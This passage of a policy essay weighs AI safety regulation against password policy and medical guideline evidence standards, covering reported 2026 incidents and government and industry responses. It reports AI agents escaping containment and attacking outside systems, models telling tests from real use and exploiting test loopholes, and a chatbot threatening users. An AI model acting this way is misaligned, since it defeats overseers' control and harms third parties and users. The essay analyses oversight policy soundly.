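Both rules are easy to check, but the ban on shared passwords succeeded because the thing checked corresponds more closely to the danger. Devices that share no password are safe from an attacker who relies on a shared one, even if they have other weaknesses. Changing a password keeps an intruder out only if the new one is hard to derive from the old one, and an auditor can't see that from the expiry setting. A system could reject new passwords that resemble the old ones, but Zhang and colleagues advised against it because users would struggle to understand why the system had refused their choice.

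The two rules also make different demands on people. A user who changes "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2" takes the same shortcut as a manufacturer that numbers its passwords. The ETSI standard can reasonably prohibit the manufacturer's shortcut, because a factory computer can generate a million random passwords and print each on a label. An employee has to remember each new password, and cannot rely on random ones unless the employer provides software to store them.

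The time lost to password expiry was easy to overlook because each person lost so little. If a company has 10,000 employees who each change their password four times a year, and each change takes five minutes, counting forgotten passwords and locked accounts, the company loses about 3,300 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. These figures are invented, but any organisation could have done this calculation in 1985. Employees also keep losing this time for as long as the rule is in force. By contrast, if manufacturers stopped using passwords, the ban on default passwords would require no work from them.

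### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Some AI practices closely resemble the British rule. For example, requiring developers to publish a contact for people who find dangerous flaws in a model would cost little and be easy to check. Requiring them to ask every model a fixed set of safety questions is more like password expiry, because an auditor can confirm that the developer asked the questions but not that asking them made anyone safer.

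The kind of evidence that ended password expiry is much harder to get for AI. The North Carolina researchers had tens of thousands of passwords, chosen under a policy that stayed the same for years, and could check each guess against the right answer. There are only a few leading AI models at any time, developers replace them within months, and nobody has an accurate list of their dangerous abilities to check test results against.

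Inspectors also have less access. Anyone can buy a camera and read its password, but an unreleased model and its test records are on the developer's own computers. A rule that looks as simple as the ban on default passwords may therefore need a right of inspection to be enforceable.

The largest difference is how much harm a mistaken repeal can do. An organisation that stops forcing password changes can watch for more break-ins and bring the rule back, and the damage will usually be limited to that organisation. A regulator that drops a test for help with biological weapons may learn of its mistake only after an epidemic. This risk is a reason to demand more evidence before withdrawing the test, but it also strengthens the ratchet that Herley described, because the defenders of any test can point to the same catastrophe.

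Regulators can still remove a test without first proving that models are safe. They could compare it with a newer one on models with deliberately hidden abilities, as in the earlier example of the university's network test. If the new test found everything the old one did and cost no more, keeping both would add expense, and the comparison would have shown no gain in detection.

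## The incidents of 2026 and the practices issued after them

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) repeatedly reached outside systems without authorisation while developers were training or testing them. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that they had failed to contain models. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Other OpenAI agents gained access to government websites in the United States and Australia. In October AISI, a government tester, published an examination of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack that nobody had authorised.

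Herley argues that each successful attack gives organisations a reason to add measures, and the incidents of 2026 did so too. Between July and December, companies, governments and a charity produced at least six documents and plans for safer development, though some had been in preparation before the incidents became public.

### Six responses

The earliest proposal was a plan for a standards body, which Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, published about a month after the US government used export controls in June to make Anthropic switch off two new models. According to TechCentral, the body would test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities before release. Developers would pay for it, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI endorsed the plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief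 executive, agreed with its direction but wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

In September Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to developers so they could verify safety measures from within. ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic had committed to this and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match it.

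On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company must adopt "robust internal controls" on its models, empower an internal team to run them, hire an external auditor to assess both, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

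AISI published its post on technical best practice on 12 October. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten "key practices" for preparing for, detecting, handling, recovering from and reporting incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, launched the ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had hosted AI executives in September.

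| Document or plan | Term used | Ground offered | Who decided | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Standards | Expert tests and predictable rules for release | Hassabis, with support from other company heads | No, but compulsory later if the tests prove effective |
| Embedded evaluators | Commitment | Someone outside the company should verify its safety measures | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Only as a public promise |
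| Joint Commitment | Responsibilities | Companies can police themselves, with outside audits | The White House and six companies | "Morally", with no penalty |
| AISI's post | Technical best practice | AISI's view of what is most urgent | AISI, which will develop the practices with industry and others | No |
| Ten practices | Key practices | Existing incident-handling methods, testing experience and expert feedback | Three US agencies | No |
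| Dumfries House Principles | Principles | Human values and responsibility | Companies and others, in confidential talks | No |

Only AISI put "best practice" in its title, and it used the term for something still to be developed. The American agencies called their practices "key", which means important but not necessarily better than the alternatives. An article in the National Law Review nonetheless calls them "best practices". A reader who saw only the article might think someone had compared the ten practices with other methods.

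The agencies had grounds for their choice. ExecutiveGov reports that they drew on established frameworks for handling cyber incidents and on NIST's experience testing advanced models, and that members of a NIST consortium commented on the text. They also built on a workshop NIST held in May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

The argument for the Joint Commitment was less consistent. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and he praised the companies' "self-policing". But the commitment depends on an external auditor, who would have to do some of that examination.

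The Dumfries House Principles rest on moral grounds. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis valued them because the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to the values people want to live by. One principle is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Another requires humans to make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. These are outcomes and principles as Barrera and colleagues use the words. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, seems to have read them the same way. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) quotes him as saying that engineers now have to turn them into "responsible practice".

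Reports differ on whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but none formally signed. On either account, there is no penalty for breaking the principles. A signature could still matter to a court or regulator deciding whether a company had made a promise to the public.

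The Joint Commitment now has deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees was weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the same date. LaCasse, citing Semafor, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that the consequences of missing them are unknown.

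### Whether the October reporting duty is law

On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models and fix them. The task force described this as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an account by Anadolu and Axios. The article mentions no way of checking compliance and no penalty.

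The announcement does not appear to have legal force. A federal body needs legal authority to impose a duty on private companies, and the task force has no evident source of that authority. Trump announced the group on social media on 4 October, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave it a role even in enforcing the Joint Commitment. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* had explained in September that there was no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm.

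Officials also still acted as if the duty did not yet exist. At the task force's first meeting, on 15 October, one member was assigned to develop "protocols and mechanisms" for companies to notify the government, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports. The next day the three agencies published their ten practices, which recommend making the reports that existing laws require and voluntarily sharing further information about incidents and near misses. On 17 October Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, was still explaining why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

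Companies may report incidents anyway. The government had shown in June that it could force a developer to withdraw a model overnight, and few companies would want to anger it by withholding a report. Clayton also said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. But those bodies enforce existing law, so they could not act on a failure to report alone unless a law required the report. Some laws already cover certain incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, all 50 states have laws on leaks of personal data, and California's SB 53 covers the critical incidents it defines.

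On 12 October, Britain's minister for AI announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, they would deal with identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. The amendments would become legally binding on companies only if Parliament passes them.

According to the National Law Review, the three American agencies defined a near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. A legislature that wanted to cover the near misses that SB 53 leaves out could start from this definition.

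### What an incident can prove

The incidents are strong evidence that agents can leave their test environments and that the precautions then in use did not always stop them. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have called that danger speculative. The incidents are much weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because a new measure might fail in the same way as the old one.

Some incidents point clearly to a remedy, as the Mirai attack pointed to a ban on shared passwords. In The T.J. Hooper, the court could compare the two tugs with others that had received the forecasts. No such comparison exists for the AI incidents, because nobody has identified a group of developers that already followed the ten practices and avoided such incidents. AISI's incident suggests that even specialist testers with no product to sell can lose control of an agent.

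A remedy also has to fit the cause. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the report is right, more warnings would have achieved little, because the company already had them. An internal team with real authority and a board committee, as the Joint Commitment requires, might have given those warnings more weight. This is plausible, but no evidence yet shows that such committees make a company act sooner.

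The proposed standards body matches the incidents less well. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The incidents happened during training and testing, when a model may be months from release. Testing finished models may be worthwhile because of other risks, such as biological weapons, but it would usually come too late to prevent an escape of this kind.

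Experience from ordinary computer security helps to some extent. After the incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to follow "established evidenced" security fundamentals. Limiting what an intruder can reach should help whether the intruder is a person or a model. But the American agencies define an ordinary cyber incident as an attack on a company's system, and the new kind as one caused by the company's own AI system. Evidence that a measure stops outside attackers therefore may not show that it can contain an AI agent.

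Developers could get better evidence, because lesser incidents are common. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. As an invented example, suppose a developer monitors 200,000 test runs in the same way and applies a new control to a random half of them. Agents exceed their bounds 200 times without the control and 150 times with it. If the control had no effect, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such trials. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which would be false if agents were acting together. The developer would also have to contain the agents in both halves well enough to make the trial safe.

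Counting incidents before and after a company adopts a practice would be less reliable, because a company with better monitoring finds more incidents and could record more of them even as it became safer. One of the ten practices includes a simpler check, verifying before work resumes that the strengthened controls would have caught the last incident. Passing this check is some evidence that the controls work, though the next incident may take a different form.

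### The dispute over industry-written rules

Supporters of industry-written rules argue mainly from expertise and speed. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards are the best available option because no ideal regulator exists. In their view, people close to the technology know more about it than legislators do and can revise a standard faster than a government can revise a rule. Standards are also easier to apply across borders. They concede that such standards aren't binding and that an industry can capture the process, but they think good design and government support can reduce both problems.

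This is a fair comparison, since real regulators have faults too. But Mueller and Yoo defend standards developed through open processes with many kinds of participant. The Joint Commitment came out of a meeting between the president and the heads of large companies, and the Dumfries House Principles came out of confidential talks. Their argument therefore supports a well-run standards body more than it supports either of these documents. Mueller and Yoo also warn that abstract principles give little practical guidance on developing or using AI.

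Events in 2026 weaken the argument from speed. The three federal agencies published ten fairly detailed practices 17 days after the companies signed four general commitments. The agencies could move quickly because their document is voluntary. A binding rule takes longer because affected people can object to it and it has to survive in court. This would be equally true if companies had written the draft.

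Hassabis's plan is meant to start quickly and gain authority later. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, and "once the assessment protocol is shown to be effective and robust", passing the assessment could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. This order rightly requires evidence that the tests work before they bind anyone. It also answers the complaint that governments fix untested ideas in law.

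The plan would need to specify who decides whether the tests are effective, and by what measure. If the developers decide, they can postpone the compulsory stage indefinitely by asking for more evidence. The results of the voluntary stage may also be misleading, because the companies that take part want the tests to work. A test that performs well with their help might fail against a developer that trains its model to pass. Before the voluntary stage begins, an independent body could set a date for the decision and specify which results would justify making the tests compulsory, such as the number of dangers the tests found that developers had missed.

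One objection to industry-written rules is that developers have an interest in keeping them weak, because strict rules cause them delays and lost sales, while much of the harm from weak rules falls on other people. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover". TechCentral also reports his view that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, succeeded because countries and firms that ignored them faced real penalties.

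Companies' record on earlier promises makes new ones harder to believe. Of the sixteen companies in the study of the 2023 White House commitments, eleven scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and the average score was 17 per cent. Some may have had better security than they disclosed, but the public cannot give them credit for precautions it doesn't know about.

Critics also worry about smaller rivals. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about an unpublished framework that the government had discussed with the leading companies in August. Developers that cannot read the framework cannot prepare for it. The Cato Institute broadly welcomes the Joint Commitment but objects that smaller and future developers had no say in it, even though courts may later treat it as the industry's standard of care. Hassabis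 would exempt start-ups and academic systems, but a start-up would lose the exemption once its model became good enough to compete with those of the companies that fund the body.

This concern underlies the dispute over antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so the leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that doing both could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

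Amodei had a reason to ask, because a court might not accept safety as a justification for an agreement between AI developers to slow down, however sincere their motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a justification for restricting competition when a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Agreeing on how to test a model is less likely to harm customers than agreeing on when to release one, so an exemption could cover agreements about testing without covering agreements about release.

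### Finra and the regulator behind it

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The comparison is useful, but Finra is only half of a system whose other half is a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The brokerage industry supplies Finra's staff and knowledge, but the government has final authority. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join Finra. The SEC must approve most of Finra's rules before they take effect, and can change them. A firm that Finra punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that Finra probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

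In its first stage, membership in the AI body would be voluntary, and no agency would have the power to correct its tests. TechCentral describes the body as working with Washington's backing, but the United States has no counterpart to the SEC for AI. The current task force has a term of only 120 days. According to El Cronista, Clayton, a former SEC chairman, has cited finance as an example of regulators developing risk models with industry. But financial firms know that the regulator can impose a rule if those talks fail.

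A voluntary AI body would also depend more on each member's money than Finra does. Finra has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing any one hardly affects its budget. If five developers split the cost of the AI body equally, each could remove a fifth of its income by leaving. An independent majority on the board would help only if those directors could displease a funder without endangering the budget. A compulsory fee would solve this, and New York already plans to charge large developers for the oversight they receive.

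Government supervision is also relevant to Ferguson's objection. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to an outside dealer without telling him why. The Supreme Court let him sue under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. By the same logic, Congress could exempt AI developers from antitrust law only for decisions that a public agency had reviewed, and give companies shut out by those decisions a right to appeal.

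Government oversight of a private regulator doesn't guarantee good supervision. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud for years from a firm that both Finra and the SEC had examined. A similar body for AI would have to find dangers less familiar than fraud, with far fewer firms to learn from. The argument for copying the arrangement is that a government regulator can correct the private body when it fails, whereas no one can be relied on to correct a voluntary body.

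### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

A company can violate the Joint Commitment without breaking any law made for AI, but it may still break the law if it misleads people about what it is doing. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

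Suppose a company tells customers that an external auditor checks its controls on AI agents, and a hospital buys its product partly for that reason. If the company never hired an auditor, the claim was false and affected the sale, so the FTC could bring a case even though no law required an audit. Signing the agreement was voluntary, and Trump called it only morally binding, but the promise became enforceable when the company used it to win customers.

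The FTC has long used this method against companies that break their own privacy policies. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain a 20-year order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. State attorneys general have similar powers, and several used them in October when they accused OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims.

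The method works best for exact promises. Anyone can check whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December 2026. It is much harder to prove that its controls were not "robust" or that it did not really "aim" to convene a committee. The Cato Institute could find no agreed judge of what counts as "robust". Company lawyers may therefore prefer vaguer wording the next time the White House asks for a commitment.

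A promise also binds only those who make it. A new developer that never signed misleads nobody by working without an auditor. A signatory can also change its policy, and if it tells customers clearly and stops advertising the old one, later customers have little to complain about. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercial models. It would be firmer in one respect, because each could sue the other for breach of contract. But they could also end it together, and outsiders would probably have no right to object.

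Enforcement then depends on whether the FTC chooses to act. Ferguson, who would bring such a case, also leads the task force's committee on law enforcement, and so helps the administration manage its relations with the companies. Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse. The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that undefined commitments give the government too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes. A statute could reduce both risks by specifying what a developer must do, which agency enforces it and what the penalty is.

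## When weak evidence is enough: medicine's rules and the dispute over AI policy

Lawmakers who require AI developers to follow specific practices will often have to do so before anyone has good evidence that those practices work. Doctors face a similar problem when patients need treatments that nobody has tested properly. Many panels that write medical guidelines handle this with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which allows strong recommendations based on weak evidence in only a few kinds of cases.

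### How GRADE separates evidence from advice

A GRADE panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, depending on how confident it is in the estimated effects of a treatment. It then makes either a strong or a conditional recommendation (older documents call the second kind "weak"). According to *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013), the strength depends partly on certainty, but also on how far the benefits outweigh the harms, how much patients differ in what they value, and what the treatment costs. For example, tacrolimus, a drug that stops the body rejecting a transplanted kidney, keeps more kidneys working than an alternative drug but causes more diabetes. A panel might recommend it only conditionally because the advantages and drawbacks are so closely balanced.

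According to a table in the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline*, all or almost all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation, and policymakers can adopt it as policy in most situations. Most informed patients would also follow a conditional recommendation, but a substantial number would not. GRADE therefore offers a rough test of when advice is ready to become a rule. For legal requirements, the test is only a minimum, because a doctor can depart from even a strong recommendation for an unusual patient, while a developer who departs from a legal requirement risks a penalty.

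Low-certainty evidence normally leads to a conditional recommendation. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, keep this rule for "all but special circumstances". Hormone replacement therapy shows why. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it greatly reduced heart disease in women after the menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Doctors took panels' recommendations to be strong, and many urged the treatment on their patients. Randomised trials later confirmed the cancer risk but found no protection against heart disease, at least for women well past the menopause. A conditional recommendation would have left more of the decision to each woman.

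### Five exceptions

Andrews and colleagues identify five situations in which a strong recommendation may be justified despite low-certainty evidence. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong.

| Situation | What a panel may strongly recommend | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's life is in danger, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps | Giving the treatment | Amphotericin for a life-threatening fungal infection, blastomycosis. It is more toxic than the alternative drug but may save more lives |
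| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or high cost is certain | Avoiding the intervention | Whole-body scans to screen for cancer, which cause false alarms and sometimes invasive tests |
| Weak evidence suggests that two options work equally well, and strong evidence shows that one does less harm | The less harmful option | Antibiotics for an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria, instead of radiation or removing the stomach |
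| Strong evidence shows that two options work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is harmful | The option without the suspected harm | Labetalol or nifedipine for high blood pressure in pregnancy, instead of ACE inhibitors |
| An intervention has modest benefits, and weak evidence suggests that it could cause a catastrophe | Avoiding the intervention | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer, which may strengthen muscle and bone but worsen the cancer |

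Only the exception for patients in mortal danger lets weak evidence of benefit justify a more burdensome treatment. The others support avoiding something or choosing the gentler option. The lymphoma recommendation is also easy to reverse, since patients who do not respond to antibiotics can still have radiation or surgery later. Most AI safety practices add to what a developer already does, so most of GRADE's exceptions give them little direct support.

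### How often panels go beyond the exceptions

Panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence without such a justification. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, examined American guidelines on heart disease and cancer. The heart guidelines contained 232 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence, and 206 of them (89 per cent) fitted none of the five situations. In the cancer guidelines, 82 of 122 such recommendations (67 per cent) fitted none.

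The problem was more common where panels relied on consensus. Among heart recommendations with low-quality evidence, 56 per cent of those labelled expert consensus were strong without fitting an exception, compared with 31 per cent of those labelled evidence-based. Consensus also favoured action, with 113 of the 115 strong consensus recommendations in the heart guidelines advising doctors to do something and the other two advising against something. Much of the support for AI safety practices comes from expert agreement, so legislators should expect a similar bias towards recommending more measures.

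These figures need some caution. The heart and cancer organisations use their own grading systems, so Yao and colleagues judged them by a standard they had not adopted, and one of the researchers, Gordon Guyatt, helped to develop GRADE. Some of the advice that failed the test also looks sensible, such as calculating a patient's individual risks before a heart-valve procedure and discussing them with the patient. Few people would want a trial before accepting that advice. GRADE users can classify such advice as a "best practice statement", which is a strong recommendation without a rating. "Best practice" here means that the advice is too obviously right to need grading. An Irish guideline on sepsis contains 18 of these statements.

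Irish guideline panels often had a recognised reason for making strong recommendations on weak evidence, but they did not give it. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations in Ireland's national guidelines had low-certainty evidence, very low-certainty evidence or no studies behind them. Of the 78 that had some evidence, they could match about 55 to an exception, mostly the one for life-threatening situations, though none of the guidelines had cited one. Most of the remaining recommendations dealt with local procedure, such as which organisation was responsible for a task.

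Results elsewhere vary widely. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* reports that in guidelines that used GRADE, 13 of 104 strong recommendations based on weak evidence fell outside the exceptions, compared with 485 of 504 in traditional Chinese medicine guidelines. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 American medical societies but does not check the exceptions. About 40 per cent of the societies' 2,303 strong recommendations had weak or unrated evidence. The paper's headline figure of 73 per cent also includes recommendations with moderate evidence, which GRADE normally accepts.

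Panels have a motive to overstate their confidence. Chong and colleagues cite earlier research in which guideline writers worried that doctors would ignore conditional advice. The World Health Organization's strong recommendations are in fact adopted more often than its conditional ones.

### The four-hour antibiotic rule

An overconfident recommendation does more damage once people are scored on it. In the mid-2000s, American hospitals published the share of their pneumonia patients who had received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The measure came from Medicare, the public insurance programme, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. It seemed reasonable because pneumonia can kill and some studies had found fewer deaths among patients who received antibiotics sooner.

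But those studies followed patients known to have pneumonia, while emergency doctors see people who are short of breath for many reasons. Doctors had previously kept testing until the diagnosis was clear. Robert Wachter explained on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog in 2008 that the measure gave doctors a strong incentive to prescribe antibiotics before the deadline even if they were unsure. Its designers had not tried it in hospitals or consulted the emergency doctors it affected. Many of the people who proposed and endorsed it had also done the research behind it.

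*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues) compared patients admitted with suspected pneumonia in 2003, when the limit was eight hours, and in 2005, when it was four. Pneumonia was the final diagnosis for 75.9 per cent of the first group and 58.9 per cent of the second. Antibiotic use increased, but death rates did not differ significantly. American Medical News (2008) reported on another study, in which doctors were 39 per cent more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia. It also reported on research linking the measure to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a dangerous bowel infection, at a small rural hospital.

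The effect may not have been nationwide. Survey data on about 13,000 emergency visits showed no difference in the rate of pneumonia diagnoses before and after hospitals began publishing their scores. Medicare and the Joint Commission nevertheless extended the limit to six hours. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* notes that little evidence supported any specific time. Medicare later dropped the timing measure.

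A panel could have used GRADE's exception for life-threatening situations to defend fast antibiotics for patients who had pneumonia, but the measure also affected how hospitals treated patients who only might have had it. Wachter suggested that some measures should count any score within a range, such as 80 to 100 per cent, as good performance. Hospitals could then have taken longer over doubtful cases without looking careless.

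### The evidence dilemma in AI

The Carnegie report defended California's disclosure law as an answer to the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues describe the same dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but recommend no particular policy. They report that evidence from testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

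Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard.

A good argument for this view is that mistaken rules can do harm and are hard to remove. Organisations kept forcing people to change passwords long after researchers had found little benefit, and the four-hour rule harmed some of the patients it was meant to protect. A standard of evidence also helps legislators choose which dangers to address, since they cannot guard against every imaginable one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of catastrophic risk from highly advanced AI. Without that check, a determined advocate can make an estimate large enough to justify any rule. Martin Casado,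 a technology investor, would therefore wait until governments understand the marginal risk of AI compared with existing computer systems.

Bommasani and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to list the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each, list the available policies, and write a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. Legislators could then agree before an emergency on what evidence would call for which response, making both panic and endless delay less likely.

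Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the people who hold much of the evidence have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company worked on fixing the problem but never published a report on its causes. There is also less evidence of harms that are hard to measure or have not happened yet. A short record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and a spacecraft with a one-in-five chance of failing on each flight would survive nine flights about 13 per cent of the time.

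Calls for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic, as they were for the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. Casper and colleagues object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The article was later updated to note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

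Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them document risks, and is similar to requiring nutrition labels on food. Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. Requiring proof first would be circular, because companies may not disclose the proof until the law makes them. Some of the proof may never exist, because lawyers advise engineers not to write down dangers in documents that an injured person's lawyer could later show to a jury.

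Their list of fifteen process measures includes registering models, reporting incidents and commissioning independent risk assessments. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments, though Illinois has since passed a law requiring annual audits.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues reserve the high standard for highly committal policy, and they support a registry and incident reporting, although they do not specify what regulators should do about either. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules. The main open question is how much harm a process rule can do. Casper and colleagues reasonably consider the danger of making a few extra companies register their models practically negligible. But the four-hour rule was also a process rule, since it only made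 hospitals publish how quickly they gave a treatment. It did harm because hospitals had to report a number that everyone wanted to be high, so a duty to report what happened is safer than one to report a good score.

### Putting an audit duty through the exceptions

Suppose a legislature wants every AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent audit each year. The auditor would compare the developer's safety claims with its confidential test records and report to a regulator. Nobody has compared accidents at audited and unaudited AI developers. The available evidence comes from other industries or uses indirect measures of safety, such as the number of errors an auditor finds. GRADE panels would probably rate this evidence as low certainty at best, so a strong recommendation would have to meet one of GRADE's exceptions.

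The exception for life-threatening situations looks the most promising. Legislators know that AI agents have escaped their developers' controls, but to use the exception they would have to assume that the danger is as serious and immediate as a spreading infection is to a patient. Doctors have some idea how many such patients die without effective treatment, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. There is also no direct evidence that audits reduce the danger, whereas there was at least weak evidence that amphotericin saved lives. The exception therefore helps persuade only legislators who already consider the risk high.

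GRADE's reasoning about uncertain benefits counts against the duty if the costs are high and certain. Audits certainly take money and staff time, and giving outsiders access to secrets creates some risk of leaks. If an audit cost $5 million, an invented figure, that would be at most 1 per cent of a covered company's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million, which is a good reason to exempt small companies. We don't have the real price of an audit or an estimate of how often auditors would raise false alarms.

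A critic might answer that developers could publish their test records instead, which would achieve as much for less money. A panel could strongly recommend publication if even weak evidence showed that it worked as well and strong evidence showed that it did less harm. There is no such evidence, and some test records would be dangerous to publish. Legislators might also have to choose between auditors hired by the developer and auditors assigned by a regulator, and they have reason to suspect that developers would hire lenient ones. Under GRADE, that suspicion could decide the matter only if there were strong evidence that the two arrangements otherwise worked equally well, and there is none.

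The exception for possible catastrophes supports avoiding an intervention whose benefits are modest. A legislature could apply it to releasing a model without an audit, since skipping the audit saves only money and perhaps a few weeks. But a man who avoids testosterone removes the suspected cause of harm, while an audit prevents harm only if the auditor finds a problem and someone acts on it. The exception directly supports withholding a dangerous model, but it supports auditing only if audits catch enough dangerous models, and nobody has shown that they do.

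None of the exceptions clearly covers the duty. The idea behind them, that a panel should have little to regret if it is wrong, supports it better. If the legislature required audits and they proved useless, large developers would have wasted some money and the public might have trusted them too much. If it did not require audits that would have prevented a disaster, the loss could be far greater. But this comparison alone would justify almost any cheap measure against a large enough disaster, and a legislature that relied on it would end up with the ever-growing list that Herley described.

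Unlike many cheap measures, audits have the advantage of producing evidence about both the developer and auditing itself. This does not count as a benefit under GRADE's exceptions, but GRADE panels can recommend using an intervention only in research. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* lists this option alongside strong and weak recommendations. The closest legal equivalent is a provisional requirement that includes a plan for collecting data.

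### Requiring a practice provisionally

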